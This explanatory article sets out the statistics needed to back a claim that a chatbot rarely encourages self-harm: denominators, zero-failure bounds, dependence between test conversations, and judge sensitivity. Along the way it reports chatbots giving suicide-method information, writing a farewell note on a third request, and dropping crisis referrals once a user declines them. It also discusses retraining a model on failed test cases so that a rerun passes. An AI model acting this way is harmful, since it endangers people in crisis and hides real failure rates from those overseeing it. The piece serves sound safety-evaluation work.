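# What evidence could show that a chatbot almost never encourages self-harm

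## What exactly does "almost never encourages self-harm" claim?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that reply in ordinary language to what a person types. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to continue a conversation one word or piece of a word at a time. Their makers offer them as general assistants for letters, recipes and computer code, but people also ask them for help with personal problems. Nearly one in five teenagers and young adults in the United States use AI for mental health advice, according to research cited in *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots respond to adolescents.

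Some of these conversations are about suicide. Developers train their models to decline requests for help with it and to point the user to a crisis line. A developer, regulator or critic who looks at the results may conclude that a chatbot "almost never encourages self-harm", and courts may have to decide whether such statements are true. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide (*Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, The Straits Times, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which brings such cases for families, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Florida has also sued OpenAI.

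Nobody can test the statement as worded. A tester first has to decide which outputs count as failures, what unit to count over (messages, conversations or users), which conversations to include in the total, and under what conditions people are using the chatbot. The failure rate is then the probability of a failure per unit under those conditions. Two honest testers who make these decisions differently can report rates for the same chatbot that differ by a factor of a thousand.

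### Which output counts

From here on, encouragement means a chatbot output that endorses, urges or helps with self-harm or suicide. This can include explaining methods or helping with preparations, for instance by drafting a farewell note. Failing to mention a crisis line, a doctor or a friend to a suicidal user is a different fault and needs to be counted separately.

Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and colleagues measured something close to how often chatbots give method information, considered on its own. In late 2024 they put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each, and coded the 9,000 answers as direct or not, as Petrova (2025) described in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. Thirteen clinicians had rated how much a direct answer to each question might help someone harm themselves. All three chatbots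 declined the questions with the highest rating every time. For questions rated one level lower, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

Those models are long out of date, but it is still hard to decide which answers to count. A calm, factual answer about lethality may contain no approval of self-harm, so a test that looks only for approval would pass it. But not every direct answer is a failure. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk questions, such as requests for suicide statistics, while Gemini answered them only a quarter of the time, which made nobody safer.

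In an August 2026 evaluation, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and invented users in crisis, and scored 14 behaviours separately. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They would still do creative writing about suicide when the details suggested that the user was writing about their own, which Transluce treats as a grey area, and in a few cases they helped with farewell notes. Axios, in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), reported from the same evaluation that a model may tell a user to seek support and then supply the text the user wanted. That reply would pass a check for a hotline number but fail a check for help with preparations.

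Whether a chatbot refers users to help can also vary independently of the other behaviours. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and nearly every chatbot now does so at the outset. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide thoughts?*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them. The scripted user then refused each time the chatbot recommended help, up to ten times. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94.

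Gemini looks far more careful on those two numbers alone, but the Claude models kept asking about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about it in only 0.7% of replies once the user had changed the subject. Nepal and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot ought to be. None of their measures tests for encouragement, so a chatbot could score perfectly on referral while drafting farewell notes. A chatbot that never says anything in favour of suicide may also stop mentioning help the first time the user declines it.

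The claim needs a written definition of "encourages" that decides in advance whether borderline replies count, such as a short story about a suicide or a factual answer about risk. Even then, people will disagree about particular replies. Clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Out of how many, and of what

Suppose a company runs a chatbot service with 100 million conversations a week. In 1 conversation in 1,000, the user shows open or indirect signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. The company claims that at most 1 in 10,000 of these at-risk conversations contains encouragement.

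| Invented service | Per week |
|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 million |
| At-risk conversations (1 in 1,000) | 100,000 |
| Failures allowed by the claim (1 in 10,000 at-risk conversations) | 10 |
| The same 10 failures as a share of all conversations | 1 in 10 million |

The last two rows describe the same ten conversations. The company could advertise "1 in 10 million" and a critic could write "1 in 10,000", and both would be right, provided that no failures occur outside the at-risk conversations. The company's denominator is all conversations, while the critic's is only the at-risk ones. A chatbot has hardly any occasion to encourage self-harm in conversations about recipes or spreadsheets, so including them lowers the rate without making anyone safer. The at-risk rate is the relevant one for a person in distress. A regulator will also want the number of failures, which is about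 520 a year at the claimed rate.

Using at-risk conversations as the denominator also creates a problem, because someone has to find them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users, and 0.15% of that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

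The two figures can't be converted into each other, because one counts users and the other counts messages, and the message figure includes implicit signs that the user figure leaves out. Neither is a share of conversations. The 1 in 1,000 assumed for the invented service is of the same order of magnitude as both figures but isn't derived from them.

OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably, and that its estimates might change materially as its methods develop. Suppose the invented service uses a detector that finds all 100,000 at-risk conversations but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other 99.9 million. The detector adds 99,900 false alarms, so the at-risk total appears to be about 200,000. If ten failures occurred that week, the company would compute a rate of 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000,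 and the chatbot would look twice as safe even though its replies were the same.

The unit matters as much as the denominator. The 1 in 10,000 rate could apply to each reply in an at-risk conversation rather than to the whole conversation. If each reply fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one failure in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At that rate, a conversation with 20 replies has about a 1 in 500 chance of at least one failure, so the invented service would have about 200 failed conversations a week instead of 10. A user who has ten such conversations faces a risk of about 1 in 50. Real failures probably cluster, since a conversation that has gone wrong once is more likely to go wrong again. With the same rate per reply, clustering would spread the failures over fewer conversations and fewer users than the formula gives.

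Counting by message can hide a failure that counting by user would show, as happened in a real case. MPR News, in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), described the chat log of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at age 29. ChatGPT had given her the number of a crisis line. It refused her first two requests to write her suicide note but wrote it on the third. A count by message would show that the chatbot declined two of the three requests, but a count by user would show a failure.

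Researchers also make such choices, sometimes in a single line of their methods. Mock and colleagues ran several versions of each scenario, changing how the simulated teenager behaved. For their headline figures, they counted a chatbot as failing a safety criterion if it failed in any version. That rule is defensible for finding weaknesses, but it yields higher failure rates than counting single conversations would, so readers need to know about it when comparing these figures with another study's.

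### Under what conditions

A failure rate applies to a chatbot as people use it, with a particular model version and particular settings. One of those settings is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. Mock and colleagues tested 18 chatbots with and without a system prompt that said the user was 13 to 17 years old and told the chatbot to put safety first. With the prompt, the overall failure rate across 22 criteria fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures on emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A prompt that lowers the overall failure rate may therefore not reduce the specific failure being studied. If a developer tests with such a prompt and then releases the chatbot without it, the test results describe a different product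 from the one people use.

Most outside researchers reach the models through an API, the connection that software developers use, rather than through the phone app, which may add instructions and safety layers. Transluce, which had special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare the two routes, found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. That finding holds for the systems compared but could change with the next update, and updates do not always make chatbots safer. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare a newer version of a chatbot with its predecessor, the newer one was quicker to stop recommending outside help.

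With these matters settled, the company might make this testable claim: at most 1 in 10,000 at-risk conversations in the public app, with the current model version and its usual settings, contains a reply that endorses, urges or helps with self-harm or suicide.

### Chance, samples and confidence

The claim is about a probability because a chatbot's answers are partly random. At each step, the language model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely option. One unlikely pick near the start of a reply can lead to a very different reply, so a chatbot may handle a message well one day and handle the same message badly the next.

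*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a model refuses a harmful request on some tries and complies, at least in part, on others. Four small open models each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received differing verdicts. Some of that variation came from the language model that judged the answers. The 15 requests about self-harm were the most stable group, with on average 99% of the answers to a request receiving the same verdict. This suggests that gross inconsistency is uncommon for these requests, but 20 tries per request are far too few to test a claim of 1 in 10,000.

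*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) therefore treats each answer as a trial with a fixed probability of failure, much as an engineer treats a component that may fail each time it is switched on. A single good answer shows little more than that failure is not certain. Estimating the probability requires repeating the trial, and Broadwater cautions that the results will seem more precise than they are if the repeated answers are not independent.

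Even when the long-run failure rate is known, the number of failures varies from week to week. If the invented service fails in exactly 1 of 10,000 at-risk conversations in the long run, it will average ten failures a week. About 19 weeks in 20 will have between 4 and 16, so a week with five failures doesn't prove that the service has improved.

The tester usually doesn't know the true failure rate and has to infer it from a sample of conversations. Suppose the tester examines 1,000 at-risk conversations, chosen at random, and finds no failures. If the true rate were 1 in 100, a sample with no failures would turn up only about once in 23,000 attempts, so that rate is implausible. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, 37% of samples would have no failures, so that rate is still plausible. A confidence level sets the cutoff for ruling out a rate. At 95% confidence, the tester rules out every rate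 that would produce a sample with no failures less than 5% of the time. This means that the method will wrongly rule out the true rate in at most 5% of the tests that use it, not that this particular chatbot has a 95% chance of being safe.

All of this assumes that the sample resembles the conversations that the claim is about. The test distribution is the mix of conversations from which a test draws, and the deployment distribution is the mix that real users produce. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users speak openly of suicide in 90% of at-risk conversations and only hint at it in the other 10%, and that the chatbot fails in 1 of 100,000 open conversations but in 1 of 1,000 indirect ones. Its failure rate in use is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

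0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109

or about 1 in 9,200, which narrowly breaks the company's claim. A test made up only of open statements would give 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the claim requires. A test with equal numbers of each would give about 1 in 2,000 and make the chatbot look five times worse than the claim allows. No one in this example has made an error of arithmetic or misjudged a reply.

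Developers often choose hard cases for their own tests. OpenAI selects conversations that are likely to draw out bad responses, because a test that every model passes cannot show progress, and it states that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. It reported that a version of GPT-5 complied with the company's desired behaviour in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The remaining 9% is not the share of real conversations that go wrong. It is also not the rate at which the model encouraged self-harm, because a reply can fall short of the desired behaviour in many milder ways.

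## How many clean test conversations does it take to support the claim?

Suppose the company behind the invented service examines *n* at-risk conversations, picked at random from real use, and finds no encouragement in any of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, a single conversation passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The zero-failure bound is the highest failure rate still compatible, at a stated confidence, with a test in which nothing failed. At 95% confidence, it is the rate at which a clean test would occur only 5% of the time:

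(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, which leaves

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand's paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* brought it to doctors' attention in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another. Even for a sample of 20 patients, the rule's estimate of 15% is close to the exact figure of 14%.

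To support a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 at-risk conversations, the company needs 29,956 clean ones, or about 30,000, which its service produces in roughly two days. If it samples from all traffic instead, the equivalent limit is 1 failure in 10 million conversations, and it needs 30 million clean ones. About 30,000 of those would be at-risk conversations, and the rest would add almost no evidence. Using a detector to find the at-risk conversations first saves nearly all of that work, but the limit then covers only the kinds of conversation the detector finds.

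Most published tests are far smaller. Nepal and colleagues ran 150 conversations with each chatbot. They didn't count encouragement, but finding none would have given a bound of 2% for each chatbot.

### The cost of a failure

One failure doesn't refute the claim, though it does make the claim more expensive to support. Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934. With *x* failures in *n* conversations, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which *x* or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

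Σ (from *k* = 0 to *x*) C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* conversations fail. With no failures, only the first term remains, giving the equation that produced the rule of three.

Some papers use a two-sided version, which allows 2.5% for error at each end. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this version to harmful outputs. Its bound for a clean test is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), or about 3.7/*n*, which would raise the company's requirement to about 36,900 conversations. The one-sided version fits a claim of the form "at most", but a tester should state which one they used.

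For rare failures, the numerators come from a standard table that physicists use to set limits on events they have seldom or never seen. The values below are from the Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a particle physics reference review.

| Failures found | Upper bound at 95% | Conversations needed to support 1 in 10,000 | Bound if the test had 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
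| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 47,400 | 1 in 6,300 |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 63,000 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 3 | 7.75/*n* | 77,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

A good chatbot can fail the smallest possible test by chance, because that test allows no failures in 30,000 conversations. A chatbot that fails in only 1 of 100,000 at-risk conversations, a tenth of the claimed rate, would still fail at least once in 30,000 about 26% of the time. If the company plans for 47,400 conversations and allows one failure, the same chatbot passes 92% of the time.

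The company has to choose the plan before it looks at the results. If it starts with 30,000 conversations and extends the test to 47,400 only when it sees a failure, it gives the chatbot two chances to pass. A chatbot with a failure rate right at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### What the 95% refers to

A confidence level describes the test method, not any one chatbot. If 200 companies each test a chatbot whose true failure rate is just above 1 in 10,000, about ten of them will get 30,000 clean conversations by luck. Those ten can correctly report an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 "at 95% confidence", even though all of their chatbots fail more often than that.

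The Bayesian approach can give a 95% probability that this particular chatbot meets the claim, but someone has to state what they believed about its failure rate before the test. The simplest starting belief, or prior, is uniform, meaning every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With this prior, after *n* clean conversations, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below about 3/(*n* + 1). With 30,000 conversations, this limit is almost identical to the one from the rule of three, so a company willing to adopt this prior can make the stronger statement with the same number of conversations.

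But hardly anyone holds that belief. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) points out that a uniform prior puts half its weight on rates above 50%. For the invented service, that would mean believing there is a 50% chance that the chatbot encourages self-harm in most at-risk conversations.

Other priors that statisticians regard as neutral give different answers. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice, gives a bound of about 1.9/*n*, so 19,200 clean conversations would be enough. Some of these priors give a bound arbitrarily close to zero. When a test has found no failures, the data do little to resolve these differences.

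Winkler and colleagues work through an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. That limit is too high to show that the new agent is as safe as the old one, which had a known rate of 0.15%. Winkler and colleagues then start from a belief centred on the old agent's rate, with 95% of the probability below 0.75%. With that starting belief, the same 167 patients give an upper limit of 0.11%, about 16 times lower.

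A chatbot company could get a similar improvement by assuming that its new model behaves much like the old one. Most of the improvement would come from that assumption, and reliability engineers have methods for limiting how much weight it is given.

### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how often an unsafe model would pass. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 would pass all of them 59.4% of the time, because 0.999⁵²⁰ is 0.594. A model that fails on 1 in 10,000 would pass them all 94.9% of the time. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, and that second model would still pass every item 81.1% of the time.

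How far a clean result should shift opinion depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Kaur compares a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with a rate of 1 in 2,000. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should then give the higher one a probability of 44%.

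Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless. If the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same 520 clean prompts shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. Kaur adds that when the rates are above about 1 in 750, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. Finding only one failure in 520 prompts also favours the safer hypothesis, though, because a model that fails at a rate of 1 in 100 should fail about five times.

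The table below gives Kaur's sample sizes for a clean test. Each column is for one unsafe rate, and the rows about odds compare that rate with a rate half as high.

| What the clean test should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Let an unsafe model pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
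| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row is the rule of three again. In the invented service, 30,000 clean conversations meet that standard, but they shift the odds in favor of 1 in 20,000 over 1 in 10,000 by a factor of only 4.5. A person who began with even odds would still give the worse rate an 18% probability. If the alternative were 1 in 100,000, the factor would be about 15. The strength of the evidence therefore depends partly on which rate counts as acceptable, and the test results can't determine that.

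Kaur derives the required shift from the cost of a mistake. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one, and let *O*₀ be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Release has the lower expected cost when the odds after the test are at most 1/*L*. A clean result multiplies the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, so that ratio must be no higher than

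τ = 1/(*L* × *O*₀)

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the odds start even, τ is 0.01 and the company needs 92,097 clean conversations. If earlier evidence has brought the odds down to 1 to 10, τ is 0.1 and the company needs 46,049. The formula doesn't supply *L*, and the company and its users would probably choose different values, since delay harms the company and failures harm the users. In the invented service, the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 is five failures a week.

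Showing that an update has made a chatbot safer takes far more data than showing that one version's failure rate is below a given limit. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The same calculation for a drop from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 gives about 371,000 conversations for each version.

These numbers are reliable only if the test conversations are independent, the tester applies one fixed rule for what counts as a failure, and the test resembles real use. If a judge catches only half of the real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate that a clean result supports is twice as high.

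A mismatch between the test conversations and real use is worse, because a clean test result sets no limit on the rate in real use unless something links the two. Kaur compared two test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries were ordinary traffic, so the comparison can't show how much such tests differ from what people in crisis write.

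Kaur also treats 100,000 trials as the most that a tester could feasibly run. With that many trials, no clean test could shift the odds by even a factor of two for failure rates below about 1 in 72,000, but the claim of 1 in 10,000 is within reach. Kaur's limit applies to independent trials, so it may look low compared with the number of test conversations a computer can generate cheaply. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, for example, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) collected more than 850,000 answers from each of two models, but used only 5,694 prompts.

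### When test conversations resemble one another

Two conversations are independent if the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of the other. Testers often break this condition to save effort. They sample many answers to one prompt, reword one scenario many times, or use the same invented user in a series of scenarios. If that user speaks indirectly, for example, how well the chatbot handles indirect speech may determine the result of every conversation with them. A hundred clean conversations may then provide little more evidence than one.

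The extreme case is a test with a single prompt. Nazeri and colleagues calculate their bounds for one fixed prompt at a time. If a chatbot gives 30,000 clean answers to the same opening message, the bound on its failure rate for that message is 1 in 10,000, but the test gives no bound for any other message.

Survey statisticians adjust for partial dependence with the design effect. If a test has groups of *m* related conversations, the design effect is

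1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how strongly outcomes in the same group go together. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when every conversation in a group has the same outcome. For rare failures, ρ is close to the probability that a second conversation in the group fails, given that the first one did. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent, equally weighted observations that would carry the same information.

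Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. With ρ at 0.1, groups of 10 give a design effect of 1.9, and groups of 25 give 3.4, which leaves 29% of the nominal sample. Correlations in practice can be much higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, put 120 prompts to models 20 times each. The correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance knowledge, has about 45 questions generated from each underlying rule. The correlation was about 0.9, so each set of 45 gave little more information than one independent question.

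Neither study is about safety, and ρ for encouragement could be higher or lower. A test built from templates has the same structure, though.

Repetition also has diminishing returns. By the same formula, the effective sample size for one group can never exceed 1/ρ, however large the group becomes. For example, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same item ten times, and the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

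The design effect is only an approximation here. It corrects the variance of an average, whereas the zero-failure bound depends on the probability that nothing fails. Kaur therefore recommends reporting the exact Clopper-Pearson interval for the raw count alongside an interval from a model of the dependence, such as the beta-binomial. In that model, each scenario has its own failure rate, and the rates vary between scenarios according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the distribution has parameters *a* and *b*, the average failure rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*) and ρ is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). The probability that all *m* runs of one scenario are clean is the product, for *j* from 0 to *m* − 1, of

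(*b* + *j*)/(*a* + *b* + *j*)

The tester raises this to the power of the number of scenarios and finds the average failure rate at which the result equals 0.05.

The table applies both methods to 30,000 clean conversations in the invented service, with ρ set at 0.1.

| Scenarios × runs of each | Effective sample size by design effect | Bound by design effect | Bound by beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
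| 30,000 × 1 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000 × 10 | 15,789 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 300 × 100 | 2,752 | 1 in 920 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 30 × 1,000 | 297 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 430 |

The two methods differ by a factor of more than four in the last row, but only the first row supports the company's claim under either method. Doubling the runs in the third row, from 100 to 200 per scenario, would improve the beta-binomial bound only to about 1 in 2,900. Writing more scenarios would help more. With ten runs of each, the company would need about 5,700 to reach a bound of 1 in 10,000 by the design-effect method.

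A clean test gives the company no way to estimate ρ, because ρ describes how failures bunch together and there are no failures to look at. The bootstrap, another common method, has the same problem. Broadwater used it to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples of whole prompts, which keeps answers to the same prompt together. But if every answer was clean, every new sample is clean too, and the estimated uncertainty is zero. The company would have to take ρ from somewhere else, such as an older model that did fail or a milder fault that occurs more often, and show how the bound changes if that value is wrong.

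### Do failures really bunch together?

Repeated sampling of other harmful requests suggests that a prompt can produce only safe answers in a few tries and still produce an unsafe one in a longer test. Broadwater and Broadwater tested two small open models on the 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. They collected five answers to each prompt from each model in one run and 150 in a separate run. For Gemma 3n E4B, 0.63% of answers were unsafe in both runs, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 84 to 290. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers went from 7.50% to 7.54%, while the number of prompts with at least one rose from 771 to 1,554.

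In the longer run, all of Gemma's failures came from about 5% of the prompts. Those prompts failed in roughly one in eight answers on average, which implies a ρ of at least 0.1. By the design effect, Gemma's 854,100 answers gave no more information than about 54,000 independent answers would.

A prompt that passes five times may still fail later. Among the prompts with no failure in the first five answers, 3.8% failed at least once in Gemma's longer run and 16.0% in Qwen's. Broadwater found the same pattern earlier in the year with about 90 prompts and four models. For every model, fewer prompts had no failures after up to 100 answers than after three.

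Similar prompts also tend to fail together, which matters for tests that rely on rewording. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to predict, from a prompt's text and the results of the five-answer run, which of the apparently clean prompts would fail later. The tenth of prompts it ranked riskiest contained 25.4% of Qwen's later-failing prompts and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% that random choice would find. The program never trained on prompts with the same underlying intent as those it was ranking, so it had found similarities across different kinds of request.

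Larsen also sorted the harmful requests by topic and found unstable verdicts for 89% of those about copyright, 22% of those about hacking and none of those about self-harm. But the self-harm group had only 15 requests, too few to reveal a weakness confined to one self-harm scenario in a thousand.

These figures call for caution because the models were small and most of the requests had nothing to do with self-harm. In the study by Broadwater and Broadwater, the automatic judge agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 answers, so some of the recorded failures were probably grading errors. A judge may also make the same error on every answer to one prompt. Still, asking Gemma 150 times instead of five revealed where it fails, though it barely changed the estimate of how often. A developer therefore needs repeated answers to find and repair weak spots, but learns more about the limits of the overall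 rate by testing new scenarios.

Published results don't always let readers make this distinction. In 2023, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. Kaur notes that this supports an estimate of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts, at 95% confidence. But Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. If one harmful answer was enough to count a prompt, there could have been from 4 to 20 harmful answers, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. That unreported number is more relevant because users receive individual answers. Anthropic also reported that one of the four prompts drew a harmful response about half the time, which is the kind of bunching that ρ measures.

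### Fixing a failure and running the same test again

Suppose the chatbot fails in 1 of 5,000 at-risk conversations, twice the rate the company claims. A test of 30,000 conversations finds six failures. The developers train the model to handle those six correctly and rerun the same test. All 30,000 conversations now pass, and the rule of three appears to give an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate.

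The second result doesn't support that bound. The formula applies only to conversations chosen without regard to how this version of the chatbot behaves on them, and the developers have just changed the chatbot to pass these ones. If the repair works only for the six conversations and close copies of them, the failure rate for new users is still about 1 in 5,000. A fresh sample of 30,000 conversations would then contain about six failures on average, and only about 1 in 400 such samples would contain none.

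The repair might have worked far more broadly than that. Training on six examples can change how a model responds to thousands of similar messages, for better or worse, but the old test can't show whether it did. The same objection applies when developers keep the test conversations out of the training data but keep adjusting the model until it gets a perfect score on them.

To get a valid bound, the company has to freeze the repaired version and test it on 30,000 new conversations. It can reuse the old conversations to check that known failures haven't returned. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access, and that developers register their decision criteria before the test. Registration matters because a company that can test as often as it likes may eventually pass by chance, even with new conversations each time. If ten successive versions all fail at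 a rate just above 1 in 10,000, and each is tested on its own 30,000 new conversations, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass without a failure. A company that publishes only that test will report a 95% bound, which readers can't properly judge without knowing about the other nine tests.

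## Can the graders recognise encouragement when it occurs?

The bounds so far assume that someone notices every failure in the test. Reading 30,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take a person 5,000 hours, so testers often have another language model read them, with written instructions on what to look for. The judge is the model or person that decides whether an output is a failure. Its sensitivity is the share of true failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs it passes.

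Suppose the invented company's judge has sensitivity *s* and never flags an acceptable conversation. A conversation gets a flag only if the chatbot fails and the judge notices, which happens with probability *p* × *s*. A test without flags therefore limits *p* × *s* to about 3/*n*, and the bound on the failure rate itself is

*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *s*)

If the judge catches 80% of failures, the company needs 37,500 clean conversations instead of 30,000.

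Some judges catch far fewer. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) tested GPT models as judges of false or unsupported statements in mental health chatbots' replies. The judges detected 9.3% of these statements in one dataset and 1.6% in another. With a sensitivity of 9.3%, the company would need about 323,000 conversations. Open approval of suicide is probably easier to spot than a false statement, but that doesn't justify assuming a high sensitivity without measuring it.

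A grader's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it can recognise encouragement. Another tool in the same study judged 86% to 90% of replies correctly but caught no false statements, because it passed every reply. In the invented service, a judge that passed everything would be 99.99% accurate at the claimed failure rate. Accuracy can also differ between common and rare answers. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a judge sorted the mental health advice that chatbots gave. It matched unanimous human labels 97.1% of the time when the chatbot had recommended something, but only 86.3% of the time in the much rarer cases where the chatbot had advised against it.

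A judge may also record a fault that never reaches the final count. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined an automated agent that takes coffee orders. Its pass-or-fail check passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check responded only to crashes and a few hard rules. The scoring form had no category for faults such as mishandling a confirmation, so the judge filed nearly all such faults under "brand voice". The judge did worst on faults that only show up across several turns.

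This was a small company's study of its own product, but a suicide test could go wrong in the same way. A grading form that asks only about tone and crisis lines has nowhere to record that the chatbot helped with a farewell note. A judge that sees only the last reply may mistake that note for an ordinary letter.

### More false alarms than failures

Suppose the judge passes 99.9% of acceptable conversations. At the claimed failure rate, 30,000 conversations contain about 3 true failures, and the judge raises about 30 false alarms. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With this judge, even a chatbot that never fails would almost certainly be flagged at least once. To have a 95% chance of no false alarms in 30,000 conversations, the judge would need to pass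 about 99.9998% of acceptable conversations.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let *c* be the specificity and *f* the share of conversations that the judge flags. Flags come from failures that the judge catches and from acceptable conversations that it wrongly flags:

*f* = *s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for the failure rate gives

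*p* = (*f* + *c* − 1)/(*s* + *c* − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language model judges. They simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. The usual 95% intervals around its raw scores hardly ever contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. But the simulation tested true rates 5 percentage points apart, while the company's claim concerns a hundredth of a percentage point.

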